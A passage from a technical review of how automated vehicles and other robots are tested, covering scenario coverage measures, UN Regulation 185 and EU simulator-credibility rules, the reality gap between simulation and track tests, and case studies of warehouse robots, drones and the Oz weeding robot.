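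Developers can check whether new types of event are still appearing in their recordings. Some count the distinct sequences of manoeuvres they have seen and wait for the count to level off. De Gelder and colleagues note that nobody knows where it will level off, so developers can't express the count as a percentage of the total.

The *Good-Turing estimate* gets round this by estimating how often new types will turn up instead of how many there are. Suppose that engineers log 10,000 events from ordinary driving, sort them into types, and find 50 types that occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next event will be of a new type is

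(types seen once) / (observations) = 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%

The last event in the log was new when it occurred only if no other event in the log is of the same type. This is true of 50 of the 10,000 events, so if their order is random, the last one had a 0.5% chance of being new. The chance for the next event is almost the same.

For a shuttle that logs 200 events a day, that is about one new type a day. These new events can't all belong to a single common type, because a type that made up 0.5% of events would probably have appeared about 50 times already. If no unseen type is more common than 1 in 10,000 events, at least 50 remain, which is why the last gaps take so long to close.

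The estimate assumes that future events will come from the same mix as past ones, so ten thousand events from July are very weak evidence about January. It also assumes that events are roughly independent, but one burst water main can cause an afternoon of related unusual events. Even if both assumptions hold, chance can easily move a count of 50 by 14 either way, so the real figure might be between about 0.35% and 0.65%.

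The result also depends on how the engineers define a type. If they separate red vans from white vans, they will find more types that occur once, and the estimate will rise although the road hasn't changed. They should settle the definitions before they count. They also can't apply the formula to designed tests, because a tester who stages every scenario twice will have no types seen once and an estimate of zero.

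A new type of event isn't necessarily dangerous, so to connect the estimate to risk, the engineers also need to know how often the shuttle fails in situations it has never met. If it fails in 1% of them, the unseen types alone cause a failure in one event out of 20,000. That is five times a limit of one in 100,000, however well the shuttle does in its tests.

### What regulators require

In their guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues call for "sufficient coverage" in the scenarios that manufacturers generate under the European Commission's 2022 rules, but they let the manufacturer choose the descriptors, such as road types and manoeuvres, used to judge it. They use "coverage" to mean leaving no situation out, whatever its likely severity, and distinguish this from testing situations in proportion to how often they occur.

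UN Regulation No. 185, the planned international rules for approving automated driving systems, contains more on coverage. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main clauses on coverage. Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) requires the safety case to explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios to give reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries, and to set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) requires the test evidence to reasonably cover foreseeable conditions and events where the vehicle will operate, including conditions beyond the ODD's boundaries. Assessors judge simulation,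 track and road tests together, so a track test can fill a gap in the simulations. An annex adds that manufacturers can measure coverage of both the input scenarios and the skills the vehicle demonstrates.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, interprets the regulation less reliably than it quotes it. It writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but assessors have to check the combined coverage of three kinds of testing, including real-world testing. It also calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion. An assessor can reject a safety case for poor coverage, but the clauses set no numerical threshold.

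This fits how negotiators have described the regulation. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The remarks are in the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) likewise expects regulators to audit whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

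Neither the European Commission nor the United Nations sets a numerical threshold for coverage. The Commission's indicative target for deaths per hour concerns risk, and a vehicle could fail to meet it even after being tested in every scenario on its list. Researchers proposed the 99% range for cut-ins as a limit on the scenario space, not as the share of that space a manufacturer must test.

#### The guidance still being written

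A separate guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and assessors apply the regulation consistently. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed that assessors judge coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's skills, the types of scenario, compliance with the rules of the road, and the connections between these four items. A footnote states that no single item can document coverage robustly, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

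The connections between items matter most. A shuttle might have driven in rain, yielded to pedestrians, passed through a crossing scenario and obeyed a red light, all in different tests. Each item would be ticked, even if no pedestrian had ever crossed in front of the shuttle in the rain. But the proposal doesn't settle how many combinations a manufacturer has to test.

In a companion proposal, the Commission encouraged manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number. GlobalAutoRegs records that the same revision removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This is defensible, because those methods work for random samples and most scenarios are designed. But the methods were also one of the few things that might have led two assessors to settle on the same number of scenarios.

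The drafters had similar trouble with criticality. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they considered several options for guidance on how to analyse it, could not agree on any, and proposed in August to delete the passage. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal to clarify that the document's examples are neither exhaustive nor compulsory, and that assessors should judge each safety case on its own merits.

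GlobalAutoRegs reports that a later version of the whole document, dated 13 November 2026, went to the World Forum's session that month. The Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If both timetables hold, the regulation will apply for at least a month before its guidance is final.

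### France's case for and against a fixed list

Regulators could avoid some of this vagueness by publishing a fixed list of scenarios. Every manufacturer would then face the same tests, and 100% coverage would mean the same thing for all of them. France has spent several years considering this.

The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport (DGITM) recommended in *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022) generating scenarios by combining different aspects of a situation, to get the best possible coverage. This produces far more scenarios than anyone can test.

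The directorate warns that a finite list of scenarios could contradict the goal of covering the widest possible range of situations (DGITM, 2025). Its first working principle is therefore to list only functional scenarios, which are described in words, and to keep them broad. For example, the single entry "A pedestrian crosses from behind a stopped vehicle" includes every speed, distance and kind of weather.

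Another principle is to consider more than two-vehicle collisions. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French report on selecting scenarios, finds that existing lists still seem insufficient and that the European Union's scenarios mostly involve the automated vehicle and one other road user. The report adds further vehicles, some of which hide another road user or block the automated vehicle's planned manoeuvre. In a lane change, for instance, a lorry might hide a motorcycle in the lane the automated vehicle is about to enter.

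Broad entries keep the list manageable, but they don't settle how much testing each entry needs, which is the hard part of measuring coverage. Two manufacturers could both tick off the pedestrian behind the stopped vehicle, one after three runs and the other after 3,000. A list of exact tests would make comparison easier, but manufacturers would know the tests in advance and could tune their software to them. A short public list works best as a minimum, alongside other tests that the manufacturer can't predict. The task force on exchanging scenario information that the UN working party set up in September 2026 could help keep such lists up to date.

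### Can anyone define enough?

Some researchers doubt that a good general criterion is possible. De Gelder and colleagues cite Piziali, who argued that there is no single best way to define coverage, even for conventional verification. Hodge and colleagues note that SACE, a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments, encourages scenario coverage but gives little guidance on how to achieve it.

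In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) contrasts AI components with traditional systems. Engineers trust traditional systems because they know the systems' operating limits and have evidence from methods such as formal verification and testing. The behaviour of AI components, however, emerges from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules. According to Sifakis, safety-critical systems need a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which AI components alone can't currently guarantee.

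If he is right, coverage has a serious problem, because every measure with a finite denominator treats one test as representative of its neighbours, whether these are other values in a grid cell or other scenes with the same tag. That assumption is fair for a rule such as "brake if the gap is under 20 metres" but much weaker for a neural network, which may recognise a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in a nearly identical one. A criterion simple enough for testers to reach 100% may therefore have little to do with where the robot fails, while one fine enough to be relevant may need more tests than anyone can run. In addition, no formula converts 95% coverage into a number of failures per hour.

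Coverage can still be useful without proving safety. An empty cell identifies an untested situation, regardless of how neural networks behave. If no one has tested the shuttle with a pedestrian in the rain, the engineers have no direct evidence about that situation, and they can start to fill the gap the same day. Low coverage is therefore a good reason to reject a safety case, even though high coverage does little to justify accepting one. Engineers can then decide when to stop testing based on the remaining risk, as Zhao and colleagues propose, and use coverage to check that the risk estimate hasn't ignored part of the ODD.

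A second reply is that the regulation doesn't need a universal criterion, because each manufacturer has to defend its own. This is workable, but the assessor then has to decide whether one company's coverage of 90% of tagged conditions is better or worse than another's coverage of 70% of pairs. The assessor can at least ask what the denominator is, who chose it, and what they left out.

Developers could also test the coverage measures, and de Gelder and colleagues identify the validation of metrics as a gap in the research. An engineer could plant 50 faults in a robot's software and run two sets of 100 tests, one with 95% coverage and one with 60%. The sets have to be the same size because larger sets tend to have higher coverage and find more faults anyway. If the first set finds 40 faults and the second finds 25, higher coverage by that measure probably does help find faults, at least ones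 like those planted. If they find 40 and 39, the developer needs a different measure, even if it has already agreed a coverage target with the assessor.

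## When can a simulator's results be trusted?

A simulator that makes the world too easy lets a robot pass tests it would fail in reality. One that makes the world too hard, or gets it wrong in some other way, can make the robot fail tests it would really pass, and engineers then look for faults that don't exist. Researchers call the differences between simulation and reality the *reality gap*. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of it in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, and they argue that the gap's importance depends on what a developer uses the results for. A shadow that is slightly the wrong shade may not affect a test's result, but a delay of a tenth of a second can turn a near miss into a collision.

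### Where the errors come from

Simulated sensors often perform better than real ones. Some tests skip them and give the planner the exact position of every object, as Liu and colleagues did with Autoware. Other tests include a sensor model, but the developer may not know how accurate it is. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad collected experts' views on this in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (2025), after a three-year project that compared track tests of a Volvo XC90 with virtual ones. One expert said that only a sensor's supplier could model it correctly. Another said that the model remains a black box to everyone else, because suppliers don't want to reveal their sensors' limitations. Even if a simulated image looks like a real one, a neural network can respond to the two differently, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out.

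Errors in a simulator's physics matter most when a test's outcome is close. At speed *v*, with a friction coefficient *μ* between tyres and road, a car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h this is 12.3 metres if *μ* is 0.8 and 14.0 metres if it is 0.7. If the simulator assumes 0.8 and the car stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian, the same car on a road where *μ* is 0.7 would hit the pedestrian at about 7 km/h. For robots that handle objects, contact is even harder to model. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot testing, lists friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise among the sources of difference between simulation and reality.

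Simulated people can be too cooperative. If every simulated driver brakes for a merging car, the tests will not expose a car that merges too aggressively. A pedestrian who always crosses at a steady 5 km/h never hesitates in the middle of the road, so the robot never has to decide whether to wait.

Timing errors are easy to overlook. A simulator can pause its world until the robot's software has finished calculating, so the software is never late. A real car at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres if its processor takes an extra 0.1 seconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only two studies that model the timing of the computing hardware.

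Finally, the software tested in the simulator may differ from the software on the robot. An engineer might simulate this week's version while the test car runs last month's, or change a setting to make the simulation run faster and forget to change it back. Even when the versions match, retraining a neural network can make it sensitive to a flaw in the simulated images that didn't matter before.

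### Verification, calibration and validation

The European Commission distinguishes three tasks that people often confuse. *Verification* checks that the simulator does what its designers specified, including solving its equations correctly. *Calibration* adjusts the model's parameters so that its results fit real measurements better. *Validation* determines how accurately the simulator represents the real world for its intended use.

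A car braking at a steady 5 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A simple simulator moves the car in steps of 0.1 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step. It gives 10.5 metres because it ignores the slowing down within each step. Engineers catch this error during verification by comparing the result with the exact answer, or by shortening the step to 0.01 seconds and seeing the distance fall to 10.05 metres.

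Engineers who skip verification may hide the mistake through calibration. They notice that the simulated car stops half a metre too far along and raise its braking to 5.26 metres per second squared, which corrects the stopping distance from 10 metres per second. From 20 metres per second, however, the real car needs 40 metres and the simulated one only 39, so the simulated car can stop in front of an obstacle that the real one would hit. Validation would reveal this only if it included speeds that the engineers had not used for calibration.

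The Commission also requires a *sensitivity analysis*, in which engineers change the model's parameters slightly to see which affect the results most. For emergency braking, these probably include friction and reaction time. If the perception software is a neural network, the colour of the parked cars may also have a surprisingly large effect.

### Comparing the simulator with a test track

To validate a simulator, engineers run the same concrete scenarios in it and on a track, with a soft dummy in place of the pedestrian. The track run never matches the plan exactly. For example, the dummy may start 0.2 seconds late, or the car may arrive at 48 km/h instead of 50. The engineers therefore record the actual values and repeat the simulation with them. Otherwise, they would mistake the effects of these differences for simulator errors.

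They also have to align the two recordings in time. At 50 km/h, an offset of 0.1 seconds looks like a position error of 1.4 metres, even if the simulator is perfect. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad's experts found this difficult because the simulated and real recordings had different time steps.

Next, the engineers compare the simulated and real runs in the order that errors spread. They check when the software detected the pedestrian, when it braked, how the car's speed and position changed, how close it came to the pedestrian, and whether it passed the test. If the simulated and real cars brake at the same moment but stop in different places, the vehicle model is probably at fault. If the real car brakes later, the engineers should look at the sensors and the timing. They need several runs of each scenario because the real car's behaviour varies too. They should set the acceptable differences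 before they see the results.

Measurements from real robots can also be wrong. *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) describes trials with a four-legged robot and small drones in which the software reported success although the trial had not run as planned. In one, an emergency stop was still on, and the researchers recorded 48 seconds of a drone sitting on the ground. Counting such trials would have raised the measured error in one set of conditions by 7%, and calibrating a simulator to them would have made it less accurate.

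Validation should establish the range of conditions in which the simulator's error is known. For the shuttle bus, the engineers might find that simulated and real stopping positions differ by less than 30 centimetres at 10 to 30 km/h, in daylight, on dry and wet roads, with pedestrians walking at 3 to 6 km/h. Outside this range, they don't know how large the error is. They may not know it for some combinations inside the range either, such as a wet road at 30 km/h if all the wet tests were at 10 km/h.

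#### Repeating simulated failures on a track

Fremont and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They found two tests that a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, failed in simulation, then ran these tests on a track, eight times in all. Five runs were unsafe, and one ended in a collision. In that run, the car braked, then repeatedly crept forward while the pedestrian dummy hesitated, and hit it.

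Fremont and colleagues also repeated tests that the car had passed in simulation. A test that had been only marginally safe produced an unsafe run on the track, but none of the clearly safe tests did. Distances in simulation and on the track often differed. In one test, the smallest gap was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in the first track run. In another, the smallest gap ranged from 3 to 14 metres between track runs, so no single simulated distance could have matched them all.

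The simulator was useful for choosing dangerous tests but poor at predicting how close the car would come to the pedestrian. Eight runs of two tests are too few to show what share of simulated failures would also happen in reality.

### Why a false pass is worse than a false failure

Suppose that engineers run 200 scenarios both in a simulator and on a track. These numbers are invented:

| | Car fails on the track | Car passes on the track |
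|---|---|---|
| **Car fails in simulation** | 14 | 6 |
| **Car passes in simulation** | 6 | 174 |

The two results agree in 188 of the 200 scenarios, or 94%, but the simulator missed six of the 20 real failures. A useless simulator that passed every car in every test would still agree in 180 scenarios, or 90%. The simulator would also do well on a comparison of overall failure rates, such as Zhao and colleagues' Risk Estimation Fidelity, because both rates are 10%.

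The six false passes are more dangerous than the six false failures. Engineers investigate failures, so they repeat the false ones on the track, find nothing wrong, and lose a few days. Nobody investigates a pass, so the six dangerous scenarios go into the safety case as evidence that the car is safe. However, engineers who see too many false failures may start to dismiss real ones.

Teams usually take only simulated failures to the track. This fills in the top row of the table but leaves the bottom row empty, so they miss the worse error, false passes. To find false passes, a team has to spend expensive track time on tests that the car passed in simulation, preferably those it passed narrowly.

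The small number of real failures also limits what the team can learn. The simulator missed six of the 20, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, at 95% confidence. Even if it had caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in seven, the same limit as for the 20 clean runs of a single test.

#### How much track testing a simulator can replace

Paired results can show how useful the simulator is. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, a method that uses paired results to improve estimates of real performance with a statistical technique called *control variates*. It can be applied to the results in the table if the 200 scenarios are a random sample of what the car will meet in service.

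Suppose that the developer simulates 100,000 more scenarios from the same mix, and the car fails 12% of them. It failed only 10% of the original 200 in simulation, so those were slightly easier than average, and the real failure rate is probably above 10% too. The size of the correction depends on the correlation *ρ* between the paired results:

*ρ* = (14 × 174 − 6 × 6) / (20 × 180) ≈ 0.67

Because the failure rates in the table are equal, the developer can multiply the two-point difference by *ρ*. This gives a corrected estimate of about 11.3%.

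No matter how many simulations the developer adds, the variance of the estimate cannot fall below 1 − *ρ*² of its original value, which here is 56%. At that limit, the 200 track tests give as much information as 360 would have given alone. This is a worthwhile saving, but simulation still cannot come close to replacing track tests. With a correlation of 0.95, the same 200 tests could give as much information as about 2,050 alone.

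### Choosing between robots and predicting failures

A simulator that gets the failure rate wrong may still show which of two software versions is better. The best-known test of this is a 2020 study by Kadian and colleagues, which compared navigation software's performance in simulation and on a real robot. Lorite-Mora reports that the correlation between the two was 0.18 under the settings of a 2019 competition and rose to 0.84 after Kadian's team tuned the simulator. At 0.18, a good score in simulation indicates almost nothing about performance on the real robot.

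The improvement shows that settings can matter as much as the choice of simulator. But a correlation is unaffected by constant errors. If every program reached its goal 20 percentage points less often in reality than in simulation, the correlation would be 1. A developer could use such a simulator to pick the best program, but not to claim that the program succeeds 95% of the time.

The low-fidelity tests that Hodge and colleagues cite showed that some faults, especially mistakes in logic, can be found without an accurate simulator. For example, a planner that freezes whenever its goal lies inside an obstacle will also freeze on a crude map. But a simulator does need accurate physics to show whether wheels will slip on wet leaves.

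Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only eight gave pass/fail or disengagement rates (a disengagement is when the automated system stops driving, for instance because a human takes over). By comparison, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, so a study that measures only images can't show whether the test results improved. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired tests with the full pass/fail table, separating routine scenarios from those close to the limit. These would be valuable, especially since 80% of the studies released no code, data or other test material.

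### Simulators learned from recordings

Engineers build most simulators from explicit models of roads, vehicles and sensors. A *learned world model* is a neural network trained on recordings to predict a robot's next sensor readings from its past readings and its actions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has announced a world model that generates data for several kinds of sensor. A world model for a robot arm can start from a photograph of a table and generate a video of the arm trying to pick up a cup.

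These models can look much more realistic than conventional simulators, and they don't require anyone to draw every building or work out the friction of every surface. But a match with recordings is weak evidence for a closed-loop test because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, it does not establish that the simulator is right once the car leaves the recorded path. Suppose the recorded car stopped behind a van and the car under test drives past it. The network has to generate whatever the van was hiding, and since most vans hide nobody, it may well generate an empty pavement.

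Simulations of robot arms have a similar problem. If nearly all the training videos show successful grasps, the network may show the cup rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed it. In both cases the error is a false pass, and the video would look convincing.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking a learned model from new viewpoints, and checking whether other road users react properly, the scene stays consistent over time, and the sensors agree. A pedestrian shouldn't vanish after walking behind a lamp post, or appear to the camera but not to the laser scanner. They also recommend keeping the data for these checks separate from the data used to train the simulator or the driving software. If the simulator and the software have learned from the same recordings, they may miss the same things.

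The paired table also works for learned models. Engineers would run the same software from the same starting positions in reality and in the model, then count the false passes. These runs need to include many real failures, because a model that always predicts success would be 95% accurate on a robot that succeeds 95% of the time.

### What the European Union requires of a simulator

The Commission lists five properties that make a simulator credible as evidence for approving a driverless vehicle. The examples here are invented:

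| Property | What the assessor has to find out | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can do, and the risks of using it | It models rain on the road but not on the camera lens |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces the target data | Stopping positions are within 30 centimetres of the track tests |
| Correctness | How sound its data and algorithms are | Halving the time step doesn't change the results |
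| Usability | What training and experience its users need | The test team knows that the rain model leaves out the lens |
| Fitness for purpose | How suitable it is for the ODD and the assessment | It is suitable for braking tests on wet roads but not for camera tests in rain |

A simulator can have the first four properties and still be unsuitable for a particular test. For example, a very accurate model of the shuttle's brakes doesn't help test its camera.

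The manufacturer must present its evidence in a "simulation handbook" and keep the handbook up to date while it uses the simulator. The handbook covers the assumptions and limitations of the models, the data behind them, staff training, and the results of verification and validation. The manufacturer must also store every version of the simulator that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to the set-up that produced it.

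The manufacturer also has to estimate the uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, then calculate how much it affects the results. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer needs a safety margin. In the braking example, if friction could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, the stopping distance from 50 km/h varies by about 1.8 metres, so a simulated car that stops 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian hasn't clearly passed.

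The Commission doesn't specify how close simulated and real results have to be. The manufacturer chooses the measures and limits, and has to justify them for each test objective. This is reasonable because an error of 30 centimetres is harmless on a motorway but serious in a car park. However, it also allows a manufacturer to choose limits that its simulator already meets. The Commission's 2026 amendment left this part of the rules unchanged.

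The assessor also depends heavily on what the manufacturer discloses. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to assessing credibility and finds that they rely on self-reported information, with few ways to check it independently. This is a particular weakness when models come from outside suppliers. The approaches also assess models one at a time, but a vehicle simulator combines many, and there is often no real-world data for the combination. Under the Commission's rules, the authority may, but need not, run physical tests to check the complete simulator.

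### The new international specification

In October 2026, ISO (2026), the International Organization for Standardization, published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the simulators used to evaluate automated driving systems. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it covers three things:

- **Performance.** The assessor looks at how well the simulator works, for example by comparing its results with track tests.
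- **Development.** The assessor looks at how its makers built it. A simulator might match ten track tests by luck, so it helps to know whether the makers tested each new release.
- **Use.** The assessor looks at how people use it, since a good simulator gives bad evidence if a team runs it outside the range in which it was validated.

Manufacturers and assessors now have a common qualification method. Qualification can support an application under UN Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's own requirements. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, funded the research behind the method. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes a similar procedure, which its developers checked against track tests at the ministry's test centre.

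ISO's scheme does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's dynamics, so manufacturers have to validate these separately. It also does not cover the performance of the driving system, so a car can perform badly in a qualified simulator. ISO said in its description of the draft that the scheme might extend to tests with real hardware or real vehicles in the loop, but the published scope lists only open-loop and closed-loop set-ups. Simulation methods are also changing quickly. Wayve, a driverless-car developer that contributed to the specification, told Highways News that it looked forward to seeing the specification cover the latest advances in simulation.

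### Situations with no real data

The Commission wants manufacturers to choose validation scenarios so that the simulator will perform the same way outside them. No finite set of tests can guarantee this, and neither can the new specification. The problem is worst in situations that are too rare to record and too dangerous to stage, such as a pile-up in fog. Simulation is most useful for these situations, but there are too few real ones to check it against.

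Developers can validate each part of a simulation and argue that the whole will also be accurate. They can measure the shuttle's braking on a wet track, its laser scanner in artificial rain, and its response to a dummy that runs into the road, then simulate all three together. This is much better than having no data, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that combining accurate parts may not produce an accurate simulation, because timing, feedback and related errors affect how the parts interact. For instance, spray from the car in front might hide the pedestrian from the scanner, which can't happen in any of the three separate tests.

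Developers can also run the scenario in two different simulators. If the shuttle stops in one and crashes in the other, at least one simulator is wrong, and the developers can investigate where the two differ. If it stops in both, the evidence that it would stop in reality is a little stronger. However, the two simulators may share a mistake, particularly if both use the same supplier's sensor model.

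A simulated failure is useful even without real data, because engineers can study it and often stage a milder version on a track. A simulated pass should count for much less. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the verdict may have to remain unresolved when a plausible simulator error could reverse a result. A manufacturer could then restrict the ODD until it has the measurements it needs, for example by keeping the shuttle in its depot when it is foggy.

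## What changes when the robot is not a car?

Tests of driverless cars draw on resources that existed long before the cars did. Carmakers have large collections of recorded drives and simulators made for driving, while makers of other robots usually build their own models on a general-purpose simulator, as Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain in *The virtual lands of Oz* (2020). No equivalent of traffic law settles which side of a corridor a robot should take when it meets a nurse. Road engineers share a vocabulary for the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate, whereas a warehouse may have only its own floor plan. Human drivers also provide a benchmark, through crash statistics and the simulated careful driver in UN Regulation 157, but there is no comparable figure for how often hospital porters hit people with trolleys.

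Many robots other than cars are slow and light. Oz, the weeding robot that Robert and colleagues tested, weighs 120 kg with its tools and moves at 0.4 metres per second. At that speed it has about 10 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 145,000 for a 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h. Its developers can therefore let it fail in a real field at modest risk. Drones and humanoids are riskier to test this way, because a sudden stop can make them fall.

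| Robot | What testers vary | Typical hazard | Usual simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor mobile robot | Layout, width of gaps, people's movements, load | Hitting a person or blocking the way | Gazebo |
| Drone | Wind, obstacles, light, payload, quality of the position signal | Flying into something or falling | Gazebo with the PX4 autopilot |
| Arm or humanoid | Position, weight and friction of objects; where people stand and reach | Striking, crushing or dropping something; for humanoids, also falling over | MuJoCo or Isaac Sim |
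| Robot that follows instructions | Wording, objects in the room, limits of the robot's body | Obeying a harmful instruction, or a harmless one in a dangerous setting | Household simulators such as AI2-THOR |

### Indoor robots and industrial practice

ANYbotics, a Swiss company, makes a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants. In the pilot phase of *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, researchers began with five simple layouts, each a ten-metre walk past boxes, cylinders or walls. An evolutionary search then changed the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible. The researchers generated one set of tests against an experimental navigation program, A, and another against a newer one, B:

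| Program | Tests generated against | Number of tests | Reached the goal | Safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 429 | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 422 | 68.3% | 11.1% |

The second row overstates B's advantage, because the search had targeted A's weaknesses. The third row is a fairer comparison, and B still does much better. In a safety stop, a separate protective layer halts the robot because it predicts a collision, so the stop is a navigation failure but not a crash. The share of remaining runs, presumably ones in which the robot ran out of time, was slightly higher for B (about 21%) than for A (17.5%). Program A did badly when gaps were narrower than 1.5 metres, because it either went in and triggered a safety stop or left to look for another route.

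ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on five of its own navigation programs. Those results are confidential, so the public evidence is a survey of eight of its engineers. All eight rated the tool effective at finding unknown failures, and one would not release new navigation software without it. Another still wanted a further phase of real-world tests. Only three of the eight had used the tool directly, and the engineers were assessing a project their own company had helped run. They asked for stairs, sensor noise and moving obstacles, which matter a great deal in a working plant.

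Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tested a wheeled robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics among moving people in a simulated warehouse. They used GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, to plan the movements of two simulated workers. After each run, the model received the results and revised the workers' paths. Across five routes, the robot caused an average of 4.0 collisions with people when the model was used to provoke them, compared with 1.1 when it received no feedback. Most of the increase came from three routes, and one had almost no increase.

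The feedback also made the simulated movements less varied on all five routes. In addition, the search scored danger by the robot's average distance from the nearest object over the whole run. A half-second near miss barely changes that average, so the smallest distance would have been a better score.

Both studies tested complete navigation systems, as does most published research. In a 2026 survey of 247 papers on testing robot software, Chur and colleagues found 47 on techniques that treat the software as a closed box and 41 on tests in the robot's real surroundings. They found only two on techniques that use the program's internal structure and three on unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. They found none on boundary value analysis, in which testers try values just inside and just outside a limit, although this is an obvious way to test the edges of an ODD.

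Testing the whole robot late in development makes faults harder to trace. If a delivery robot hits a chair, the cause could be the laser scanner, the map, the planner or a delayed message between them. Chur and colleagues also found that researchers often choose tests ad hoc, from their own experience, and define coverage incompletely or not at all. Their survey is good evidence of gaps in research, but it counts papers, and few people publish papers on routine unit tests, so it is weak evidence that companies skip them.

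### Drones

The tool that ANYbotics adopted began as a way to test drones. It reconstructs the obstacles from the log of a real flight, then varies them to make the flight harder. A crude simulator can be enough for testing drones too. Robert and colleagues cite a study of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, in which most of the bugs appeared under simple conditions.

Drone tests can go wrong without anyone noticing. Lorite-Mora, who described the grounded drone with its emergency stop still on, also had a drone that flew at 0.5 metres in a campaign meant to test it at 1 metre. To catch such errors, he automatically checked the set-up before each trial and the recording afterwards. He then tested the checks by deliberately introducing faults on real robots and in simulated teams of up to 20. The checks rejected every trial with a fault they covered, but faults that no working check covered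 still got through and changed the results. The share of laboratory recordings with complete records rose from 6.3% to 86.2%, partly because the laboratory previously had no rule about what to record.

These figures describe the quality of the testing, not how often drones fail. But a failure rate from poor testing means little. Lorite-Mora cites a ten-month campaign with a service robot in which the team listed only 7% of its recordings in a test report.

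### Pass rules for a robot with no rulebook

Naïo Technologies, the French maker of Oz, had no formal list of what the robot had to do. Its staff judged field tests by watching. Robert and colleagues needed a rule that a program could apply to hundreds of runs, so they used *property-based testing*, which checks every run against statements that should always hold, whatever the field looks like. They based the verdict on five properties:

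- The robot weeds the rows in the right order.
- It makes each U-turn in five to seven manoeuvres.
- It does not hit vegetables or the red stakes that mark the ends of rows.
- It stays inside the field.
- It stops within a set distance after reporting an error.

They had also planned to check the robot's speed, but the simulator left out engine braking and made the robot too fast downhill.

A program generated 80 random fields with different rows, crops, weeds and terrain, and Naïo's robot attempted each field five times. It failed 192 of the 400 runs, including 142 in which it hit plants or stakes. Three quarters of the failed runs involved a problem with a U-turn. Naïo's own simulated check, which usually used a single standard field, had not revealed the U-turn problem, and the company later rewrote the U-turn software from scratch.

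Naïo also tested the same software outdoors, in five sessions. Between them, the two kinds of test found six problems that the company confirmed as real:

| Problem | Field tests | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty U-turns | Found | Found |
| U-turns that need too much space | Missed | Found |
| Wrong guesses after losing sight of a row | Found | Found |
| One stake detected as two | Found | Missed |
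| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found after a new check |
| Skidding | Found | Missed |

The simulated images were too clean to produce double stakes, and the simplified wheels could not reproduce the skidding. The simulator also produced two problems that the real robot did not have. Even so, the crude simulator found four of the six problems, and the 400 runs took only about 24 hours.

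The main limit of property-based testing is that it catches only the faults its properties cover. The poor alignment appeared in the simulated runs, but none of the five properties covered it, so the researchers found it only after the field tests prompted them to add a check. The properties also allowed the robot to abandon a job if it reported an error and stopped safely, so a robot that did this at the start of every field could pass. A useful set of properties needs at least one that requires the robot to do some work.

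#### Comparing two runs

*Metamorphic testing* compares related runs instead of judging each one separately. Robert and colleagues describe an earlier drone test in which researchers rotated the simulated world by 180 degrees, so that the drone flew south instead of north. The drone should have behaved similarly in both runs. Robert and colleagues did not use this method on Oz, but a tester could rotate a whole crop field in the same way and require Oz to weed the same rows, without having to specify the ideal path.

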